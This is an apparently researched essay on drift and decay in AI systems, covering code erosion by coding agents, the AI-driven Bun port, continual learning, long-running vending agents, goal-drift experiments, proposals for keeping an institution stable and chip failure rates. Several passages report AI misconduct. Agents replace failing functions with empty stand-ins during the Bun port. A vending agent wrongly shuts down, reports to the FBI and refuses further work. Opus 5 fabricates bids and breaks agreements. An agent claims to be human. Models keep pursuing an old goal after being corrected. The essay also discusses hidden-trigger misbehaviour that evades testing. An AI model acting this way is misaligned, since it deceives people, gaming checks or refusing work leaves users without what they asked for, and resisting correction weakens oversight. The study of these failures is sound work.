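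Long records of changes to a single system avoid some of this problem. *Does Code Decay?* (Stephen Eick and colleagues, 2001) examined more than 15 years of changes to a telephone switching system's software. It found mixed but on the whole persuasive evidence that the code had become harder to change, and some signs that maintenance aimed at improving the code could slow the decay. Ayelet Israeli and Dror Feitelson (2010) studied 810 versions of Linux released over 14 years. The average complexity of its functions (the small named units that make up a program) had fallen, but mainly because programmers had added many small ones. This result does not settle whether the older parts had become harder to change.

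A better experiment would use two programs that behave identically, one with a long history of changes and one newly written. Equally skilled programmers would add the same features to both, and researchers would compare the time taken and the number of new bugs. They would have to decide beforehand which features count as content and which require a new architecture. Hanson would be right if the older program were harder to change and the gap widened with the number of past changes, especially for features that require a new architecture. The experiment would be very expensive with human programmers, but AI coding agents, which write and edit code with little supervision, could make it affordable.

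### Code that agents keep changing

In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) ran part of such an experiment. They wrote 36 programming problems, each with three to eight stages (196 stages in total). In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches Python files, then extends it to other languages, then adds searches for patterns in a program's structure, and so on. At each stage the agent receives the new requirements and its own earlier code, but not the previous conversation or the tests that will judge its work. An agent that designs its first version only for Python must later extend or rework that code to handle other languages.

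The researchers measured how far complexity had collected in a few large functions. They gave each function a mass,

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

where complexity is roughly one plus the number of points at which the function can branch. "Erosion" is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. For example, a function with a complexity of 16 and 100 lines has a mass of 160. If the rest of the program consists of eight functions with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines each, they also have a total mass of 160, so erosion is 50%. The researchers also measured "verbosity", the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly wordy.

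Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. Compared with 473 Python projects by human programmers, the agents' code was 2.0 times as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose, and the human projects deteriorated less often and by smaller amounts. Those projects were also survivors, since people had chosen to keep and publish them. None of the 15 models completed a whole problem without failing a test. Successive models from the same company differed in how well they kept their code in order:

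| Model | Stages with every test passed | Average erosion | Average verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 Codex | 9.7% | 73% | 50% |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 64% | 46% |
| GPT 5.4 | 10.7% | 51% | 33% |
| GPT 5.5 | 14.8% | 49% | 32% |
| Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 70% | 43% |
| Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 75% | 44% |
| Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 76% | 48% |

OpenAI's models improved on both measures of quality while Anthropic's got slightly worse. Both companies have since released stronger models, which may do better.

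In the main runs, agents were told only to solve the problem and keep track of the other software their programs needed, so they had little reason to tidy up the code. Agents asked for good code started with cleaner programs, but these deteriorated at the same rate. The instructions also raised the cost of each stage by about 12% and lowered correctness by 2.3 percentage points. These results fit Lanier's suspicion that choosing whatever is easiest now, even when it makes work harder for later programmers, might persist if machines wrote the code.

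The experiment does not show how much harm the erosion does. The average cost of a stage more than doubled between the start and end of a problem, and agents passed the tests of basic functions less often. But the programs were also larger by then, and the new requirements may have been harder. Giving the same late requirement to agents working from clean code would separate these causes, but Orlanski and colleagues did not do this. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports that in ordinary open-source projects, teams that adopted the AI code editor Cursor worked faster for a while, but their code became more complex and stayed that way, which contributed to a later slowdown.

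### The Bun port

AI might make code decay faster and still make decay matter less, if it also makes repairs much easier. Bun is the most striking case so far. Sumner had written it in Zig, a programming language in which programmers have to release memory themselves, and its leaks and crashes kept coming back. Rust checks much of this automatically. But Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, and Sumner thought rewriting them by hand would take three engineers a year, with no time for other improvements. He says the team would never have done it.

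In May 2026 he had AI agents do it in 11 days. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and the agents used a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, so his account also advertises his employer's product. He describes the process as follows:

1. Sumner and Claude spent about three hours writing a guide to translating Zig into Rust, and agents worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory.
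2. An agent translated three of the 1,448 files as a trial, and others checked the results.
3. About 64 agents at a time translated the rest. Two reviewing agents, which saw the changes but not the author's reasoning, looked for faults in each piece of work.
4. The agents fixed some 16,000 errors that stopped the code from compiling.
5. They then worked through Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million individual checks, until every test passed.

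Sumner watched for most of that time and corrected the instructions when something went wrong. At one point the agents interfered with each other's unsaved work, and at another they replaced functions that would not compile with empty stand-ins instead of repairing them. The job would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or 31 cents per line of the original.

By July, Sumner counted 128 old bugs that the new version fixed and 19 that it introduced, about one new bug for every seven fixed. All 19 had got past the tests. One came from a step that the programmers had placed inside a safety check. Zig always carries out the step, but Rust removes such checks, and everything in them, from the release version. The new version no longer had the leak that had raised memory use to 6,745 megabytes after 2,000 builds. Its memory use levelled off at about 609 megabytes.

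Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, disputes what this proves. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), he blames Bun's bugs on years of rushed features and neglected repairs, and argues that its developers could have removed the bugs in Zig if they had put in the time. He also asks why anyone should trust tests that missed so many mistakes in the old code to catch them in a million new lines. Kelley had fallen out with Sumner and is defending his own language, but the 19 regressions support his doubts about the tests. If he is right that more engineering time would have fixed the bugs, the cost of that time becomes more important.

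Some evidence from outside Anthropic suggests that the port works. Prisma (2026), a software company that runs customers' programs on Bun, had encountered memory leaks and lost connections in the old version and reports that the Rust version passed the same tests. In July, the programmer Simon Willison found the Rust version of Bun in a copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agents that did the port ran in Claude Code, which runs on Bun, so they rewrote software that they were running on. This is close to what Lanier doubted a neural network could do, although an engineer chose the task and supervised it.

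The port also fits Lanier's trade-off between fast change and large change. Sumner kept Bun's architecture so that anyone who understood the Zig code would understand the Rust code. A tangled design in Zig would still be tangled in Rust, and he left refactoring for later. Hanson's distinction between architecture and content also gives a mixed result. A programming language used to be architecture in his sense, because changing it meant changing nearly everything. Mitchell Hashimoto, a software engineer whom Willison quotes, says that languages increasingly no longer lock projects in. If he is right, AI has made at least one part of architecture much more like content.

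Other projects may not be able to do the same. *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, an article in the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, says that rewrites usually overrun. The old program keeps gaining features that the new one must match, so an estimate of nine months can turn into more than two years. An 11-day rewrite largely avoids this problem, but the article says that a team would also need an engineer who knows the code very well, a very thorough set of tests and a large budget for AI. The rewritten program still needs ordinary maintenance. Bun released its first Rust version on 20 August 2026, fixed 202 issues in the next release on 4 September, and then had to repair a fault that this release had introduced.

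Cheaper rewriting would matter even if Hanson is right that changes always make software harder to change. Suppose that each change makes every later one g dollars more expensive, and that a rewrite costs R dollars and restores the original ease. If the owner rewrites the program after every N changes, rot and rewriting together add about

gN/2 + R/N

to the average cost of a change. The total is smallest when N = √(2R/g), and is then √(2Rg). If g is one dollar and a rewrite costs a million, the owner should rewrite about every 1,400 changes and will pay an extra $1,400 or so for each. If the cost of a rewrite falls to $10,000, the owner should rewrite ten times as often and will pay about $140. Nobody has shown that AI can do this kind of rewrite, which would replace the design as well as the language, for a program as large as Bun. The agents would also need some way to check that the new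 program did everything users relied on in the old one, and Bun's tests missed 19 faults even when the design stayed the same.

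## Whether a learning system drifts when every bit is correct

A tangled program stays the same until someone edits it, but an AI system that learns changes as it works. Even if every stored bit stays exact and every chip calculates correctly, the system may behave differently next year because of what it has learned in the meantime. *AGI and Lock-in* concedes that error correction "does not protect against unpredictable changes that arise from correct processing of data".

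An institution can't avoid drift by forbidding change, because an AI system working in the real world has to learn new facts and adjust its rules of thumb. If its goals are mixed in with that knowledge, as people's values seem to be, it is hard to be confident that learning will never shift them. An operator can freeze the weights, keep training them, or leave them fixed but let the system build up context (the instructions, messages and notes it works from), and each choice causes a different problem.

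### Frozen weights

Companies that offer language models usually freeze a model's weights after training and then release it. The weights do not drift after that, but they become outdated. A model whose training data ended in 2025 still gives the 2025 tax rates after those rates change. Lehman described the same problem in ordinary programs.

If 3% of the facts a job depends on change every year, about 26% of what the model learned about the job will be out of date after ten years, and about 78% after fifty. The real rate depends on the subject, since prices change every week and the boiling point of water does not change.

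An operator can fix much of this without changing the weights, by giving the model a search engine or a folder of current documents. This only works when the model looks things up instead of answering from its weights, and a document can supply a new price more easily than a new skill. Eventually the operator has to train the model further or replace it.

*AGI and Lock-in* considers a much more extreme remedy, stopping the world from changing. An institution with enough power could halt technological and social progress, and its AI systems would then have little left to learn. But if the institution halted progress too early, it might never develop the means to leave Earth before the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable.

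### Training that never stops

According to *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024), neural networks are hard to train continually because they forget old skills and lose the ability to learn new ones.

A very small model shows how forgetting happens. It has two weights, multiplies each by an input, and adds the results. Both weights start at 1, so when the inputs are (1, 1) the model gives the correct answer, 2. Its operator then trains it only on a new question, with inputs (1, 0) and the correct answer 3. Because the second input is zero, training changes only the first weight, from 1 to 3. The model then gets the new question right, but its answer to the old one rises from 2 to 4. Weights of 3 and −1 would have answered both questions correctly, and training on a mixture of the two would have produced them. The model lost the old answer because the operator stopped training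 on it. Developers can prevent this by keeping their old training data and mixing it with the new, although retraining on the old data takes computing time.

Loss of plasticity, in which a network loses the ability to learn, is less obvious. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) describes a network that learned to tell two kinds of image apart, then two other kinds, and so on through thousands of tasks. It got 89% right on an early task but only 77% on the two-thousandth, about as well as a much simpler linear model. The researchers, led by Shibhansh Dohare, reported in a fuller 2024 study in *Nature* that networks could keep learning if the training method continually reset a small fraction of their least-used units to random values.

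One cause is a common type of unit called a ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Training can change a unit's input so that it is never positive. The unit then always outputs zero, and the gradient that would adjust it is also zero, so it never learns again. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that two standard game-playing programs lost their ability to learn when their task kept changing. Replacing the ReLUs with units that have one output for positive inputs and another for negative ones reduced the problem, but the programs still forgot what they had learned.

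Researchers have proposed several other causes and are still working on the theory, as *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) shows. The networks in the early experiments were far smaller than today's language models and faced thousands of abrupt changes of task, so their figures may not apply to those models. Loss of plasticity would matter most to a system that had to keep learning for centuries in one set of weights. An operator who has kept the data can train a new network, but it would be a different model.

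### Agents that run for a long time

A model with frozen weights can still change its behaviour within a single job, because everything it reads and writes becomes part of its context. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested how long language models could keep doing a simple task. Each model was given $500 and a simulated vending machine, and had to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and pay a fee of $2 a day. A run used about 25 million tokens, but the model could see only the last 30,000 and relied on its saved notes for anything older.

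Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model, ended with an average of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for a person who did the job once. Its worst run ended with $476 and no sales. In that run the agent tried to stock the machine before a delivery had arrived, got an error, and treated it as a system failure. It announced that it had closed the business, reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI, and refused to go on. The worst run of another model, o3-mini, began with the same mistake about a delivery. Later, for about 1,300 messages, the agent typed out descriptions of what its tools should do instead of calling them. In most of these cases the agent only had to wait a few hours and check again.

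Backlund and Petersson doubt that a full memory caused the breakdowns. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory filled, and GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory than with a smaller one. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the memory filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.17. That low correlation is weak evidence because it depends on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, whose sales stopped long before its memory was full. Without that model, the correlation rises to 0.81. Even a correlation of 0.81 would not show that full memories cause failure, since a model that uses fewer messages per simulated day would reach both points later. The transcripts suggest a simpler explanation, that one misunderstanding entered the context and everything the agent wrote afterwards built on it.

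Newer models do much better. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, from the company that Backlund and Petersson founded, lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. It also gives agents better tools for notes and reminders, so its scores are not comparable with the old ones. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led with an average balance of $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. According to Andon Labs, the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year and show no sign of getting worse. Epoch AI's page on the benchmark takes its scores from Andon Labs' leaderboard, so it is not an independent check.

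An agent can behave badly without drifting from its goal. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 made up supplier bids, broke agreements with competing agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. If that is right, the agent behaved badly because it pursued its goal of making money so single-mindedly, not because it had drifted from that goal.

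Real customers also pressure agents in ways that a simulation may leave out. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), an agent-run vending machine that Andon Labs and Anthropic set up in Anthropic's office lost money at first. Staff talked the agent into steep discounts, and it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Andon Labs has since put an agent named Luna in charge of a shop in San Francisco, with $100,000 and two human employees.

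Researchers keep building longer and harder tests. *AutoVend* (2026), which tracks agents' performance over time and at different scales of business, lists five other tests from 2026 that put an agent in charge of a shop. *CEO-Bench* (2026) also tests long-term management. Results outside retail are less reassuring. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) tried 15 leading models on 77 long computing tasks and concludes that keeping up productive work and preserving progress are still among the main difficulties.

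### Measuring goal drift

An agent might also keep working competently but towards a different goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this by having language models manage a simulated investment fund. The instructions set a goal, such as keeping the portfolio's carbon emissions low. The agent then faced pressure towards a competing goal, such as higher profits, from emails and news articles, none of which contained an instruction to switch. The researchers measured the share of its budget that the agent invested in line with its instructions. If that share was 80% without pressure and 60% with it, the drift score was 0.2.

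Four models from 2024 all drifted. When the instructions merely stated that the goal was profit, pressure to cut emissions produced drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93. Instructions that called profit the agent's "one and only goal" reduced drift considerably. Pursuing a temporary goal and then returning to the main one was harder for the models. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps on the temporary goal. In 240 such runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never had a drift score above zero for its new investments, but after the longest temporary phases it sometimes failed to sell a few of its old ones.

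Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause by replacing parts of the agent's history. When they substituted a single token repeated thousands of times, most models drifted much less, so distance from the instructions alone does not seem to matter much. When they replaced the agent's own replies with the same meaningless sentence, drift increased with the number of replacements. This suggests models copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

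Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models and added a harder version. GPT-4o mini managed the fund for 30 steps and drifted, and a newer model then took over with the whole history in its context. In the table, "thinking" marks versions that write out their reasoning before they act:

| Model | After 30 steps under pressure | After taking over from GPT-4o mini |
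|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | Almost no drift | Returned to the original goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking) | Almost no drift | Usually identified the goal but did not fully return to it |
| Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash (standard) | Almost no drift | Usually drifted further |

In a related test, several models invested new money correctly but kept the unsuitable shares they had inherited. But when the task was to order a queue of hospital patients, nearly every model recovered after taking over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted inherited drift. It is no longer among the strongest models, and its successors may resist better.

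Menon and colleagues also found the opposite problem. When they changed the agent's instructions halfway through one experiment, two models kept pursuing the old goal. That might suit an institution that wanted its goals to stay the same, but it would hinder an owner trying to correct a mistake.

Drift need not keep growing. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that in long conversations it levelled off, and that reminding the model of its goal lowered the level. The simplest equation with this behaviour is

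drift after the next turn = a × present drift + b

where b is the drift that each turn adds and a is the fraction that carries over from one turn to the next. If a is below 1, drift settles at b/(1 − a). With a at 0.9 and b at 0.02 it settles at 0.2, and a reminder that halves b also halves that level. If a is 1, nothing fades and drift grows without limit. A conversation that levels off is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a would stay below 1 over years of work.

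### An institution that outlasts its members' drift

Finnveden and colleagues accept that individual AI systems may drift and ask whether an institution made up of them has to drift as well. They argue that it does not, and that with AGI such an institution could pursue almost any chosen goal for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They assume that the builders can give AI systems roughly the goals they intend, which they acknowledge nobody yet knows how to do. The institution would then protect the goal as follows:

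1. **It stores the goal in a mind.** Nobody can ask the authors of the Bible what they would have thought of a new technology. An institution could keep an exact copy of an AI system, or of an emulated human brain, that understood its goal in detail. When an unclear case came up, it would start the copy and ask.
2. **It resets its workers.** Systems doing routine jobs go back to a thoroughly tested state as often as the work allows.
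3. **It asks several judges.** For an important decision, the institution starts many copies of the original mind, gives them the evidence in different orders, and lets them compare their conclusions.
4. **It supervises experienced systems.** Some jobs need long experience. Copies that have learned less, and so have had less chance to drift, check the work and block anything dangerous.
5. **It avoids what it cannot settle.** If some argument keeps dividing the judges, the institution picks a safe but imperfect option and keeps its systems away from that argument in future.

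Voting among the judges has the same weakness as voting among calculations run on one faulty chip. The judges are copies of one system, so an argument that misleads one may mislead them all. Changing the order of the evidence exposes errors that depend on how the case is presented, but not errors that the original system would make under any presentation.

The supervisors have a different weakness. They know less than the systems they check, so they may not be able to tell a good decision from a mediocre one. Finnveden and colleagues ask them only to prevent catastrophes. For example, an AI researcher might spend months on a design, and copies of it that had spent a day on the design would have to approve the result. Engineers have begun to separate work from supervision in a similar way. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) keeps the working models frozen and trains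 another agent to bring them back to the task when they drift.

The institution would also test its systems in simulated emergencies. A system that had turned against it might pass every test and misbehave only on an input that the system could recognize but the testers could not produce, such as the factors of a very large number. Finnveden and colleagues suggest placing a system under supervision whenever an input like this appears, and checking its internal calculations for signs that its goal has changed. They are unsure how readable future systems will be, but think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for readable systems could eventually have them.

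### What a daily reset costs

Suppose an agent buys supplies for a hospital, and every night its operator clears its context and reloads the original weights. The agent cannot drift further than one day's work takes it. But it also cannot remember that a supplier sent the wrong gloves last week, so it needs notes to be of any use.

Those notes can bring the drift back. Suppose the agent may approve orders of up to $500 on its own, and it takes the limit from the previous day's notes. Each day the agent is busy, so it stretches the limit by 1% and writes down the new figure. After a year the limit is about $18,900, although the agent never went more than 1% beyond the figure it read that day. The weights are the same as on the first day, and every note is stored exactly as the agent wrote it. If the agent read the limit from a file it could not edit, it would never approve more than $505.

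The operator could therefore lock the rules and let the agent write down only facts, but the line between rules and facts is not always clear. A note that a supplier has never overcharged the hospital is a fact, but it may lead the next day's agent to stop checking that supplier's invoices. A fresh copy could catch more of this drift by comparing all the notes with the original rules every evening, but it would need time to read the notes and some of the same experience to understand them.

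Menon and colleagues' handover experiment shows that a model can drift even when its weights are sound and its instructions are correct. Several of the models that took over the fund still followed the pattern in the earlier agent's actions. They were given a complete record of those actions, so the experiment does not show how much drift a short page of notes would cause.

A longer interval between resets would let the agent learn more on the job, but would also give it longer to drift. Finnveden and colleagues say that resetting human minds in this way would raise severe ethical problems, and that AI systems might also have interests that matter.

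### Doubts about lasting for millions of years

All these precautions respond to one objection, that an AI system's goals may not be separable from the rest of what it knows. If they were separable, the institution could store the goals in a separate file and protect it like any other data. Finnveden and colleagues do not claim to have fully answered the objection. They call their arguments about storage and outside threats solid, but are less certain about goals because they cannot identify and rule out every source of drift. Setting aside alien civilisations, they still think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. They are most confident about millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation willing to stagnate could last that long.

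Experiments cannot settle whether an institution would avoid permanent drift for a million years. To have an even chance of lasting that long, its annual risk of such drift must be below about one in 1.4 million. A model completes five simulated years on Vending-Bench 2, and even five years without a failure would be compatible with an annual risk as high as 45%. The case for such stability therefore rests on argument, since the present evidence shows only that agents have become much steadier over a year or less.

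A goal can also shift because the words that define it change meaning. Suppose an institution must ensure that every person has one vote, and someone then invents a way to copy minds. The stored judge has to decide whether a thousand copies of one person get a thousand votes. It may never have considered the question, and its answer could depend on how someone explains copying to it. Finnveden and colleagues would treat a new judgment as drift if it plainly contradicted the original goal, if a less-informed copy of the judge rejected a fair summary of it, or if it changed with the order of the arguments. They admit their method might not remove all arbitrariness. The summary test is also difficult, because a good decision can sound terrible to someone who has not heard all the reasons for it. If the judges cannot agree, the institution can keep the goal stable by refusing to allow mind-copying,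 so that the case never arises.

Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, discusses an objection from Hanson's blog that even a government in firm control of its own society may have to change to keep up with rivals that could attack or threaten it. This is separate from Hanson's general view that systems become fragile as they adapt. Karnofsky agrees that technology seems less likely to remove competition than to remove ageing, accidents or disorder, but he thinks competition might still end. The first country to develop advanced AI could gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead, the great powers could divide up space by treaty, or settlements in space could prove easier to defend than to attack. He adds that even endless competition might have a predictable result, with the most hard-working and aggressive digital beings taking over most of the galaxy.

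Competition also makes precautions against drift harder to maintain. Frequent resets, forbidden subjects and a halt to new technology would all slow an institution down, and a rival that accepted more drift could overtake it. *AGI and Lock-in* avoids this problem by assuming that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set up the institution and let it defend itself. Its argument is much weaker for a harmful AI system that has to keep learning to survive against rivals of similar power.

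Karnofsky lists lock-in as one of the two weakest points in his case that this could be the most important century in history, and says he is "far from confident" in his thinking about it. For the technical case he relies on *Value lock-in notes* (2021), a set of informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. Riedel also co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, so the two works do not support each other independently. Karnofsky offers one argument of his own about time. A society could decide to fix its values in any year, and once it has, it may never get the chance to reverse the decision. Over a long enough period, that would make lock-in likely even if few people wanted it in any given year. But the argument assumes that a society can make its values permanent, so it is not evidence that drift is preventable.

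## How fast the hardware wears out

The entropy argument is strongest for hardware, the one part of an AI system that wears out. Even a system whose goals never drifted would stop when its last working chip failed. Since nobody disputes that hardware eventually fails, the useful questions are how many years that takes and which parts fail first.

### How chips and their surroundings fail

An AI chip has no moving parts, but the metal inside it moves. When current flows through one of its copper wires, the electrons push atoms along with them. Over the years this leaves a gap at one end of the wire, which can break the circuit, and a pile of metal at the other, which can touch the next wire. Engineers call this electromigration. They estimate how long a wire will last with Black's equation, which dates from 1969:

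mean time to failure = A × J⁻ⁿ × e^(Eₐ/kT)

*Extending Silicon Lifetime* (2025), a review of ways to make chips last longer, defines the terms. A depends on the metal and the wire's cross-section. J is the current density, or the current per unit of cross-sectional area. The exponent n is between 1 and 2 for copper, so doubling J cuts the wire's life to between a half and a quarter of what it was. Eₐ is the energy an atom needs to break loose (0.8 to 1.2 electronvolts for copper), k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. Because T is in the exponent, a small rise in temperature greatly shortens the wire's life. By this equation, a copper wire at 90 °C lasts a third to a half as long as one at 80 °C.

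Engineers can't wait decades for wires to fail, so they stress test them until they fail within hours, then extrapolate to years of normal use, according to *Toward Accurate, Large-scale Electromigration Analysis and Optimization in Integrated Systems* (2026). A small error in Eₐ causes a large error in the predicted lifetime. A wire that fails after 10 hours at 300 °C would last about 7 years at 100 °C with the same current if Eₐ is 0.8 eV, and about 59 years if it is 1.0 eV. Designers also choose a target lifetime and calculate the highest current density that allows it, so a chip's lifetime is partly a design choice. Some short wires never fail from electromigration, because the displaced atoms build up stress that opposes further movement. Engineers call these wires "immortal", although they can still fail in other ways.

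Transistors age too. Each contains a layer of insulation a few nanometres thick that slowly traps electric charge, so the transistor needs a higher voltage to switch and switches more slowly. Manufacturers allow for this by setting chips to run slower than they could when new. Eventually, defects in the insulation can join into a path that lets current through, and the transistor fails.

Outside the chip, the weak points include the solder joints that connect it to the circuit board. The chip and the board expand by different amounts as they warm up, which strains the joints. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Behavior and Mechanism of Solder Joint Under Thermal Mechanical Coupling Loads*, found that the strain concentrates where a joint meets its metal pad, and that cracks start there. *Reliability Evaluation of Fan-Out Type 3D Packaging-On-Packaging* uses a standard formula for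 the number of heating and cooling cycles a joint survives:

N = C × ε^(−η)

Here ε is the strain that remains after each cycle because the solder does not spring back. For a common lead-free solder, C is 0.235 and η is 1.75. The joint lasts about 740 cycles if each cycle leaves a strain of 1%, and about 2,500 if each leaves 0.5%. For a server that heats up and cools down once a day, that is about two years and seven years. Running steadily therefore wears solder less than stopping and starting.

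Fans, pumps and disk drives have moving parts. Their bearings wear, seals leak and dust collects. Drives have one of the best public failure records because the storage company Backblaze (2026) publishes its data. In 2025 its annual failure rate was 1.36% across 344,196 drives, or about one in 74. Its fleet is growing and includes many new drives, so this rate does not apply to a drive in its fifteenth year.

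### The bathtub curve

Engineers often plot a part's failure rate against its age as a bathtub-shaped curve. The rate is high at first, while parts with manufacturing defects fail. It then stays low for some years, when most failures are random, and climbs again as parts wear out. Electromigration, transistor ageing and solder fatigue mostly cause failures in this last phase. Testing new parts under stress removes many of the early failures.

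The Titan supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, which ran from 2012 to 2019, provides an unusually long record of hardware failures. It had room for about 19,200 GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common kind of AI chip). *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023) counts more than 30,000 GPUs over Titan's life, which implies that technicians installed more than 10,000 replacements. *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions* (2025) finds many more failures in an old batch of these GPUs than in a new one, so a single failure rate would describe neither batch well.

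A GPU's position in its cabinet mattered as well as its age. Of the 19,319 GPUs that *SSH-Net* (2026) analyses, 22% had at least one of the two main types of failure, a memory error too large for the chip to correct or a lost connection to the rest of the server. GPUs in the top cage of each cabinet survived less well than those at the bottom. *Scalable Structural Estimation of Networked Infrastructure* (2026) notes that Titan's cabinets had a persistent temperature difference from top to bottom and that all the GPUs had the same specification. This makes heat a likely cause, as Black's equation predicts.

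### Interrupted jobs and dead chips

Most recent data come from companies training large models, and these companies usually count interruptions. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes 54 days of Meta's training run on about 16,000 H100 chips, during which the run stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of the stops for firmware upgrades and similar work. The other 419 were unplanned, about one every three hours, and confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused about 78% of the unplanned stops. Still, the chips spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, and only three stops needed significant work by people.

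Tom's Hardware used Meta's figures to estimate that about 9% of H100s would fail each year. The estimate divides the 220 interruptions caused by faulty GPUs or their memory by about 2,400 chip-years of running. This counts every interruption as a dead chip, but a chip that freezes and works again after a reset can interrupt many jobs without needing to be replaced. The 9% figure is therefore closer to an upper limit on that run's failure rate than to a measurement of it.

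Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) shows how different a count of failures can be from a count of dead chips. It reports 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 63 servers with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs each. Error codes from the GPUs identified ten of them. If those ten were all dead chips, the annual loss would be about 13%. But Nvidia's recommended response was to restart the program in two cases, reset the GPU in six and reboot the server in two. These recommendations don't prove that the chips were healthy afterwards. Three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job, sometimes only because it had become slow.

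A newer Meta run on about 32,000 GPUs had fewer interruptions for its size. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, put the rate at 2.3 per day for every 1,000 servers:

| Cluster | Period | Events | Events per 1,000 servers per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3 run, about 2,000 servers | 54 days | 419 unexpected interruptions | 3.8 |
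| Meta's newer run, about 4,000 servers | About 74 days, from the rate | 678 unexpected interruptions | 2.3 |
| Lablup's cluster, 63 servers | 55 days | 17 failures | 4.9 |

The Meta rows are based on an assumed eight GPUs per server, and Lablup's 17 events are too few for a precise comparison. Salpekar and colleagues credit part of Meta's improvement to removing misbehaving GPUs more aggressively. In their data, all 37 interruptions from numerical errors, including wrong results from chips that seemed to be working, came from seven servers, so one bad machine can cause several interruptions. Engineers also interrupt training deliberately, mostly to change the code. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) counts 9,582 such manual interruptions in three months.

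Larger clusters stop more often even if each part is equally reliable. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 18 minutes. Restarting all the GPUs together takes about 10 minutes, which leaves only 44% of the time for training. They propose restarting only the group that contains the fault while the others carry on, which raises the useful share to 80%. These losses arise because thousands of chips must work in step, and the same number of chips doing separate jobs would lose far less time.

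Some failures do need a technician to replace a part. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month, with many of the failures needing repair by the vendor. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) simulates a large cluster and assumes that recovery takes three to five days after a hardware failure and three hours after a software failure.

Modern GPUs can put off some of these visits by switching to a spare row of memory when a row goes bad. Operators replace GPUs that repeatedly fail to make the switch, which can happen when the spare rows run out. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,168 GPUs in the Delta supercomputer at the University of Illinois over 855 days. On average, each GPU server was available 99.5% of the time, or down about seven minutes a day. But Delta had staff to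 reset the system, and one memory error continued for 17 days because nobody was watching for it.

### A cluster that nobody repairs

Suppose that 10,000 chips keep running in a data centre that nobody enters, and that a fraction r of the survivors fails for good each year. After t years the number left is

10,000 × (1 − r)ᵗ

At a 5% annual loss, about 60% of the chips remain after ten years. At 9%, the figure from Tom's Hardware, about 39% remain. These calculations assume that a ten-year-old chip is no more likely to fail than a new one, which is exactly what the bathtub curve denies. In the last column below, the loss stays at 5% for five years and then rises by five percentage points every year:

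| Years without repair | Chips left at 5% a year | Chips left at 9% a year | Chips left if the rate rises after year five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7,738 | 6,240 | 7,738 |
| 10 | 5,987 | 3,894 | 2,486 |
| 15 | 4,633 | 2,430 | 120 |
| 20 | 3,585 | 1,516 | Probably none |

The rising rate is only an illustration, but the second and fourth columns are identical for the first five years, so those years are a poor guide to the next fifteen.

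An AI system in charge of the building could also make its chips last longer by running them cooler or using only a few at a time. If it needed only 1,000 chips but left all 10,000 running at a 5% annual loss, it would be short of chips after about 45 years. If it ran 1,000 and kept the rest switched off, it would need 50 replacements a year, and the 9,000 spares would last 180 years. That assumes spares do not age. Chips that are switched off undergo almost no electromigration, which requires current, but they can still corrode.

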